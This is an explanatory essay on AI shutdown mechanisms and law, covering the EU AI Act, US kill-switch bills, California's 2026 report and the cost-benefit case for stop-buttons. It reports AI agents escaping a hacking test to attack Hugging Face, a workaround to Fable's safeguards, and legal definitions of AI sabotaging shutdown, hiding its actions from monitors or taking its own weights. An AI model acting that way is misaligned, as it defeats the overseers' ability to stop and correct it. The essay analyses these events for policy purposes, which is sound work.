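No government has announced that it will let a language model launch nuclear weapons, but officials could ask one for advice in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London pitted three models against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in about 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave in.

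These results are a reason not to assume that a model will show restraint. They don't show that models are more aggressive than people, because no people played the same games. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models behaved similarly overall but differed in particular actions, and the differences depended on the model and on how the researchers set up the simulation.

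Even the language of the question can be part of the setup. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same board game in different languages. Each model is given nine fixed rounds of rising tension and then picks a move from 0 to 10. Moves 0 to 5 are diplomatic and economic, 6 to 8 are conventional military operations, 9 publicly arms nuclear weapons, and 10 launches them. Because the history is fixed, earlier choices can't explain a difference in the last move. If a model's advice changed with the language, that would be a serious defect in a crisis between countries that don't share a language.

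Only one side in this game has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates the opponent and wins the game, so a model that picks 10 may simply be playing well. The researchers chose the game format partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The results are therefore weak evidence of what those models would advise if they thought the question was real.

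*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control. A test closer to Petrov's problem would give a model ambiguous sensor data, most of it from false alarms, and ask whether an attack was under way. Researchers could then show the model's answers to trained officers, give them ten minutes to decide, and count how often they rejected wrong answers.

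## What do laws and pending bills require?

Laws on civilian machines and AI can carry penalties, unlike governments' promises about nuclear launches. A law can require a company to build a stop into its system. It can also require whoever runs the system to have people who are able and allowed to use the stop, or it can let a public official order the company to use it.

A company could have a good shutdown script but nobody on duty at night who is allowed to run it. If a government notices a danger before the company does, it may lack the legal power to make the company act. The table shows which of these gaps each law or proposal addresses.

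| Law or proposal | Status | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Adopted, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Duty to build a stop, duty to have people able to use it, power to order withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Power to demand withdrawal |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted, applies from 20 January 2027 | Duty to build a stop and a way to supervise |
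| US export controls | In force | Power to cut off foreign users |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Duty to build a stop, power to order its use |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | Proposed | Duty to build a stop |
| US Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | Standards for finding and controlling AI agents |
| US FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Power to suspend development |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Duty to build a stop |
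| California's November 2026 report | Proposed | Duty to build and demonstrate a stop, power to order its use |
| UK amendment | Proposed | Power to order a shutdown |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | Power to suspend a service |

### The EU's "stop" button

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, usually its developer, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as software that sorts job applications or judges whether somebody can repay a loan. Others are safety parts of products such as lifts. The Act became law in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages.

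The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state can be hard to identify for software. Suppose a recruiter stops a sorting program after it has processed 2,000 of 3,000 applications. If nobody looks at the other 1,000 before the interviews begin, those applicants will lose their chance. It would be safer to put their applications in a queue for people to read, and perhaps to hold back any rejections the program has already written. The act doesn't define a safe state, so providers and the committees that write technical standards must work it out for each kind of system.

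The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse its decisions. They should stay aware of automation bias, but Article 14 leaves providers to work out how to achieve that.

Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when people follow the instructions. A recruitment firm that buys software with a stop-button would therefore also need someone who knows when to press it and has the authority to do so.

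If a face-recognition system matches a passer-by to a name on a list, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A second check adds limited protection if both people are inattentive. Testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about 86 percent of dangerous commands. If two people independently missed errors at that rate, both would miss about 75 percent of them. Checking a face is a different task and may go better, but the calculation shows why the act's competence requirement matters more than the number of people.

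None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules would have started to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Once the duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaks them could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

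### Withdrawing an AI system from the EU market

The AI Act also lets a national authority order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system already in use if the authority finds that the system breaks the rules. The authority must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. Authorities can make little use of this power until the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply.

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2026. It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. But the act does not require these models to have a stop-button. Article 14 applies only when somebody builds such a model into a high-risk system.

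The EU took this procedure from ordinary product law, where it works well enough for goods such as toasters. A faulty toaster that stays on sale for another two weeks may cause a few fires, but an escaped AI agent could attack a great many companies in that time. According to an article on Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms, it is also unclear how the EU's power would work when a company hosts an AI system outside the EU and the harm occurs inside it.

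### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, will replace the machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the general requirement for emergency stops and adds rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning mainly those that use machine learning.

The control system of such a machine must not let it act outside its defined task and movement space. It must record data about safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. A warehouse robot could therefore learn a faster route around the shelves, but not one that leaves its assigned area. If it learned to pass too close to people, there would have to be a way to undo that.

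The requirement that people can always correct the machine is close to corrigibility, but it specifies only the result and leaves the method to engineers.

The regulation also requires self-driving mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person receive information about the machine remotely. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate picture of what the machine is doing, and an alert when something dangerous is happening or about to happen. The only remote actions allowed to the supervisor are starting the machine, stopping it and moving it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

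This requirement goes further than an emergency stop because it also covers the information a person needs before deciding to stop. But a manufacturer can still sell a robot with an excellent supervisory screen to a warehouse whose only supervisor is watching 60 other robots.

The regulation also requires an outside body to assess some safety components that rely on machine learning before they go on sale. This should reveal some faults that a confident manufacturer would miss. But if a component keeps learning, the assessors have to judge how it might change as well as how it behaves when tested.

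### How Mythos and Fable went off for everyone

The United States has nothing like Article 14. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, no current rule requires developers of powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene when a model behaves dangerously. When the government wanted to shut down a model in June 2026, it had no law written for that purpose.

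The models were Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to Mondaq, the government thought hackers could use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The government used an export-control order, a tool meant to keep sensitive technology from going abroad, to direct Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

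Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in California much like sending it overseas, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality. It could not tell which users were American, so it disabled both models for everyone, including British customers, who lost access without warning.

An order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans because Anthropic had no way to block foreigners alone. If it had already verified its customers' nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans. Such checks would burden ordinary customers, who might reasonably object to showing a passport to use a chatbot. Still, the case suggests that before anyone issues an order, officials and companies need to agree on what a company can switch off separately.

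The customers had little protection. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits it from providing, and they exclude liability for customers' resulting losses. Hosting the model in a British data centre would not have protected them, because the company could still shut it off from elsewhere.

Fable, at least, did not stay off. Anthropic released a new version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September, as 9to5Mac reported.

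Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the use of export law awkward. He said it had no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a law written for the purpose.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The secretary of homeland security would carry it out through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

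The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If renting one AI chip costs $2 an hour, that is 50 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about seven months. As chips become cheaper, a model of a given size could fall below the threshold. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year, which might correct for this.

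The company must also operate the system or a product that contains it, offer the system to others through an online service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. A large retailer with a small AI business would not qualify, because its other revenue doesn't count. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

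Under these conditions, a company could argue that the law doesn't cover a model it uses only internally, because that model has no outside customers and earns nothing directly. This matters because OpenAI was running its models internally when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A new developer could also release a very powerful model, and its revenue wouldn't count until the following year unless the secretary changed the definition first.

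### What the companies would have to build

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop "inference", the process in which a trained model handles requests
- end users' access to the system
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
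- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping inference. It might include further training, or the software around the model.

While writing the rule, the secretary would have to consider requiring graduated measures, including slowing the model, cutting its computing power, disabling a single capability such as running code, suspending the model, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Because the secretary would only have to consider these measures, the final rule could be stricter or looser than the list suggests.

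The text does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown or to have trained staff ready for one. CISA would publish voluntary standards within 180 days, and these could recommend drills. OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down the last version of a model it owned. If companies must maintain a shutdown capability but don't have to test it, such delays could go undiscovered until the next emergency.

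A clause about small faults adds to this problem. If a technical defect leads a company to break the law and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill does not count it as a violation. This is sensible for a form delayed by a software error, but a company whose shutdown system failed when it was needed might use the same clause if it repaired the system within the 30 days.

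### When the government could order a stop

The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct the developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
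- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of loss of control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights without permission. But the definition sets no minimum amount of harm, so read literally, it could include a shopping assistant that learns to recommend expensive goods when its developer wanted it to find cheap ones. The main protection against absurd results is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and urgency of the incident. The secretary would also have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

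The power is narrow in one respect, because it can be used only after an incident has happened. Lieu's office describes the bill as allowing an order against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", and says that it addresses both the attack on Hugging Face and the problem with Mythos and Fable. Based on the bill's text, it is doubtful that it addresses either.

The government acted against Mythos because of what hackers might do with it. That fear alone is not a covered incident, so the secretary would have had to wait for one or use export law instead. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in the list of measures the secretary must consider when writing the rule for companies.

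The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of hacking skills, and the bill excludes what happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped that environment. OpenAI could answer that its test was still running and was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence about systems that escape from a test.

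### Orders, appeals and fines

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company itself would carry out an order. Officials would have no direct access to its servers and no button in a government building.

A company that receives an order would have to act as soon as practicable. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users what is happening as far as it can, and confirm to the secretary that it has obeyed. CISA would then check the company's compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or some other forensic review. Preserving the weights would let investigators study the model afterwards, but it would also leave files that a thief could copy.

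"As soon as practicable" does not set a deadline in minutes or hours. The government may also learn about an incident late, because a company would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so under this rule its report would have been due on 4 August, just over three weeks after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill doesn't forbid the court from suspending the order while it considers the case.

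The bill sets no maximum length for an order and doesn't say when the secretary must lift one. If a company argued that the danger had passed, there would be no rule about who had to prove it. The secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the action ordered, which would give legislators a chance to object.

A company that broke the law could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order or the duties that come with it. The $20 million daily maximum would equal about two weeks of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, and about three and a half hours of revenue for one that earns $50 billion. The largest companies might find it cheaper to pay than to switch off their main product, but the secretary could also refer the matter to the attorney general, who can ask a court to intervene.

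### The other bills in Congress

The AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, according to Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. The company would decide when to use the switch, and the government could not order its use. This prevents officials from misusing such a power, but the switch would not help if the company failed to notice the danger or didn't want to lose the income.

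On 16 September Kennedy tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the matter first. Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. The $100 million and $500 million thresholds in Lieu's bill matter to Paul's question because they would exclude most medical software.

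*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which concerns organisations that have AI agents on their networks, sometimes without knowing it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them in real time, and revoking an agent's access at any moment. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents. The standards would be guidance for other organisations.

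An inventory would help a bank stop an agent that an employee installed and forgot. It would help less against an agent that came from outside and had no reason to identify itself, like those that attacked Hugging Face. Revoking access could still limit the damage once somebody found the agent.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to letting the government act before any harm occurs. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The bill would also create a system of licensed independent organisations to assess how companies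 respond to risks. Because the bill applies to AI development, it might cover an unreleased model that falls outside Lieu's bill.

None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber. Lieu said he wanted his to pass in 2026, in an interview reported in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). But in mid-September the House had only one working week left before a break that lasted until after the November elections. Paul's objection blocked the fast route for Kennedy's bill but did not defeat it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Sources disagree on whether the Stop Rogue AI Act has been introduced. Gottheimer's office announced its introduction on 9 September, but a week later WLRN listed it among bills that had not been formally introduced.

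This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

### California from SB 1047 to the 2026 report

Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant ending the training and operation of the model and of modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. The duty therefore didn't cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Developers would also have had to take into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

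Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected more to its choice of models than to the idea of a shutdown. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have given more weight to whether a model was used in a risky setting.

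Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, after the summer's attacks by AI agents, when he ordered state officials to convene experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order did not require any company to install a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order also told officials to speed up two new laws, SB 813, on independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors.

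The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came from California's Government Operations Agency. Newsom presented it on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News. It recommends that developers of large AI systems have independently verified procedures for containing risks and shutting down their models. According to CalMatters, they would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. This is stricter than the federal bill, under which a company could apparently maintain that ability without ever demonstrating it.

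The state could also order a shutdown, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the system. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.

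Suppose a test shows that a model can design a dangerous virus, but nobody has yet used it to do so. The California proposal might allow an order if officials had strong enough evidence that the threat was imminent. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably require them to wait for an incident. California's approach could prevent more harm, but it relies on officials' predictions, which may be wrong.

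CalMatters describes the power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. That would make it a last resort, and probably a rare one. Officials would also have to decide how long to wait for a company's answer before concluding that it has refused.

The report recommends giving companies 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, instead of the current 15 days. An emergency power is of limited use if officials learn of the emergency two weeks later. The report also recommends letting the state limit the use of AI to design new AI, and having officials rather than companies choose which auditor tests a model. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

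None of this is law, and California officials can't currently order an immediate shutdown on these grounds, although they can go to court afterwards. In the same week as the report, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. A California bill signed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent.

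### Britain and China

A British member of parliament has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Mondaq, the amendment would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system, or of a data centre running one, if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the technology had been compromised and was likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale or harm human life.

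The word "compromised" normally suggests that somebody has broken into a system. A model that caused trouble without any break-in might fall outside the power, depending on how a court read the word. The power over data centres is broad, since one building may serve thousands of unrelated customers. But it could be useful if the government knew which data centre the danger came from but not which program was causing it.

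Britain's existing export controls might let the government keep some AI technology from leaving the country, but they would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home. The amendment is meant to close that gap, though it would do little about models running abroad.

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and distributing it. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. The rules mainly concern what a service publishes and don't require a general shutdown button for a model that is out of control.

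Newer Chinese rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality. A draft from December 2025 required such a service to end promptly when a user asked to leave, for instance with a button or a keyword. It also required a person to take over the conversation if the user spoke of suicide. Under the draft, a user's request to leave would end only their own conversation, and the model would keep running for everyone else.

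## Should stop-buttons and human-only modes be mandatory?

The bills in Congress and the California report are based on the assumption that companies won't keep a reliable way to stop their AI systems unless a law makes them. Hardly anyone objects to compulsory emergency stops on conveyor belts, but requiring them for AI models and agents is controversial, partly because a stop can be expensive and partly because somebody has to control it.

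### The case for a duty

Designers can't foresee every error, so they can't build a specific safeguard against each one. A stop-button lets people halt the system when they notice any error, including one nobody anticipated, in time to prevent at least some of the harm.

For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models from different developers classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. No stop occurred in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis. When vehicles, robots or AI agents caused the harm, there was mostly no technical means to stop them. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, there was usually a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. A duty to build a stop would therefore help mainly with vehicles, robots and agents. The 80 percent figure is probably too high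 as a general rate, because systems stopped before they do any harm may never enter the database.

Companies also have too little reason to stop their systems in time, or to pay for the ability to stop them, because they lose revenue by stopping while much of the damage from carrying on falls on strangers. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. A company with such large bills would find any pause painful. On the other hand, companies have reputations to protect, and OpenAI delayed training runs after the attack on Hugging Face without being legally ordered to.

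A stop has to be in place and tested before an emergency, as Knight Capital's technicians learned when their router kept trading. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by Ted Lieu's office, praises the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act for dealing with the problem before a crisis forces Congress to. The campaign group ControlAI points out in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who notices a problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

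Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes a similar argument about governments' ability to restrain AI development as a whole. Governments could lose that ability if powerful chips spread widely or someone released a catastrophically dangerous model, and they might not know when they had lost it. He recommends preserving it now, while doing so is relatively cheap. This reasoning supports testing a stop-button at least as much as building one, so a law that accepts an untested button provides only part of the benefit.

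The last argument would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. Somebody who delegates a task still has authority over it, so they should be able to take it back without proving that the system did it badly. This supports human-only modes as well as stop-buttons. If a city can switch off its benefits software but has no staff left who can process claims, it can't take the task back. The argument is weaker for people who delegated nothing. A job applicant never gave the employer's software any power, and would probably gain more from a right to have a person review a rejection than from a stop-button.

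### When is it worth stopping?

It makes sense to stop a system when

p × a × L > C,

where p is the probability that it will cause harm, a the share of the harm that stopping would avert, L the loss if the harm happens and C the cost of stopping. The threshold for p is therefore C/(a × L). If the loss would be $100 million, a stop would avert half of it and stopping costs $1 million, the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2 percent.

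The threshold depends heavily on how fast people act. If they take so long that a stop averts only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to 10 percent. It also depends on who pays. If the company would pay for only a tenth of any harm, or $10 million of the $100 million loss, but would bear the whole cost of stopping, its own threshold would be 1/(0.5 × 10), or 20 percent. It would then have a financial reason to keep running a system with a 15 percent chance of disaster.

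A cheaper measure can be better than a full stop. Suppose that slowing the system costs $100,000 and averts a fifth of the harm. Slowing it is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 0.5 percent, and is better than a full stop until the probability reaches 3 percent. At 3 percent, both measures save an average of $500,000 after their costs.

The rule is less useful for extreme losses. If the possible loss is $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.002 percent, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. An official could then justify almost any shutdown by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

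### A hundred false alarms

The probability p usually comes from a warning, and most warnings of rare events are false. Suppose an emergency happens on one day in 10,000, about once in 27 years, and a detector catches 99 percent of emergencies but gives a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary days. In 10,000 days, it will produce about 100 false alarms and one true one.

When the alarm sounds, the chance that the emergency is real is therefore only about 1 percent, which is below the 2 percent threshold. A company that stopped its system at every alarm would spend about $101 million over the 27 years to avert about $50 million of harm. Its staff would also learn that alarms are nearly always false and would be more likely to ignore the real one.

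But 1 percent is enough to justify slowing the system while somebody investigates. Suppose a second check confirms 90 percent of real emergencies and only 10 percent of false alarms. If it confirms the alarm, the probability of a real emergency rises to about 8 percent, and a full stop is worthwhile. This works only if the two checks err independently, as is also required of satellites and radars in nuclear warning.

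The calculation also gives a rough upper limit on the value of being able to stop a system. With one emergency in 10,000 days, the yearly chance is about 3.7 percent. If the staff always recognised the emergency, a stop would save $49 million after its own cost, so the ability to stop would be worth up to about $1.8 million a year. A round-the-clock shutdown team could easily cost more than that. A mandate therefore makes sense for systems that could do great harm, but much less sense for an app that suggests recipes.

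### A button nobody presses

One objection to a mandate is that it would make people feel safer than they are. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the government requires instead of competing on safety.

A mandate may reduce competition over some safety features, but customers can hardly see whether a company's shutdown procedure works, so there is probably little competition to lose. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, claims that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who can't. If he is right, companies already have a good commercial reason to build a stop-button, and the law is less necessary.

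Even a stop-button that works may give false reassurance if nobody presses it. Perez describes an accident near Boston on 27 February 2026, when Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

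Publicity about the death may have helped as much as the campaign. Professional training doesn't guarantee success either. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon an unstable landing approach, but according to a 2017 study that Perez cites, they do so only about 3 percent of the time. The objection is therefore a good reason to require drills and measure their results, but not to leave out the button.

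### When people are the weaker judges

Requiring a person to take part in a decision can make the decision worse, as Vaccaro and colleagues found for tasks that the AI did better than people when each worked alone. Suppose software that reads medical scans misses 5 percent of cancers and doctors working alone miss 10 percent. A hospital that switched to a human-only mode while the software was working normally would double the number of missed cancers. But if a faulty update made the software miss 30 percent, patients would be much better off with the doctors. The hospital should therefore keep the human-only mode available but seldom use it.

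Autonomous systems can be required to have a stop function without a person controlling every stop. Perez notes that the safest design sometimes has the machine stop itself before calling a person. Some certified flight-control systems override the pilots.

A general duty to keep a human-only mode is harder to justify. Nobody could sort a large email provider's spam by hand, and a company would waste money maintaining a plan to do so that wouldn't work. The duty seems reasonable for services that people can't go without and that trained staff can still provide, at least in reduced form. A law could require a hospital to show once a year that it can treat emergency patients for 24 hours without its AI systems, and let the hospital decide how.

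### Customers, small firms and open models

A shutdown hurts people who depend on the system and have done nothing wrong. The US government's order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Mythos and Fable. Kohli (2026) then complained, in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, that a model that businesses around the world had built their workflows on had vanished overnight. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

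The cost of stopping should include these losses, whoever bears them. If a shutdown would cost customers $20 million instead of $1 million, the threshold in the example rises from 2 percent to 40 percent. Narrower stops and working backups lower it. US workplace law already addresses this problem for factories and chemical plants. A court that halts a dangerous operation must let the necessary staff shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

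Restarting needs rules too, since every unnecessary day offline adds to the cost. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other instruments on AI governance and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could resume.

Small developers might struggle to pay for shutdown staff and regular tests. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt nearly all of them through its cost and revenue thresholds, but an opinion article in CyberScoop objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of risk. Both worries are reasonable, but lowering the thresholds would cover many harmless systems along with more of the dangerous ones. Basing the requirement on what a system can do, such as move money or control machinery, would help, as would letting a small firm meet it through the company that hosts its model.

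A duty to stop every copy of an open-weight model would effectively ban its developer from publishing the weights. Developers could comply with a duty limited to the copies they control, as in California's SB 1047, but someone else would have to be responsible for the other copies. The obvious candidate is whoever runs them, just as a factory owner is responsible for a machine after the manufacturer delivers it. However, a criminal running a copy at home would ignore this duty.

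### Could an AI system's own interests count?

If an AI system could have experiences that matter to it, switching it off might harm it. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have other morally important kinds of agency. Nobody knows how to test for this reliably. A system's plea to stay on would be weak evidence, since it may have learned to write such pleas from human text.

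Even if the system has interests, stopping it need not destroy it. As long as its weights and memory survive, somebody can start it again, so a stop may be closer to anaesthesia than to death. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. People also accept quarantine and other restrictions on humans who may endanger others, although nobody doubts that humans have interests. The objection therefore seems stronger against deleting a system, or stopping it for trivial reasons, than against having a stop-button.

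### Who should hold the power?

Some people who accept that companies need a stop-button don't want the government to control it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it is dangerously unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They also cite a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused, so many people do want some way to slow or stop it.

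Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act think companies can't be the only ones with the power to shut down AI systems. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to be able to act when a system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. Connor Leahy of ControlAI says the government must be able to shut down AI systems that threaten national security. ControlAI imagines a regulator who learns of an imminent emergency and needs several companies to stop at once, which no single company could arrange.

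The order against Anthropic shows why others are nervous. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

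The government and Anthropic disagreed about nearly everything in the stopping rule. The government said the possible loss was large and a shutdown would help prevent it. Anthropic said the loss was small and a shutdown would avert very little of it, because hackers could use another model. The government published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders had no good way to tell who was right.

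Critics suspected that the order was worse than a mistake. CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that the US government had reviewed Fable before its release, then disabled it within 24 hours of a corporate complaint while fighting the same company in court. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now use a kill switch whenever somebody reports a vulnerability. A rival could exploit such a power by reporting a vulnerability at a convenient moment. The law professor Christakis is more cautious in *The Anthropic episode*. He thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or may have been disproportionate, but that either way it was not a kill switch deliberately aimed at Europe.

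The risk of abuse is a reason to define and limit the government's power to shut down models, since it has already shut down two without any law written for that purpose. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects that officials used "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available. Days before the shutdown order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block dangerous models on the basis of third-party assessments, with protection against political favouritism. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to take more control of AI whatever anyone says, and wants security measures that distribute some of that power.

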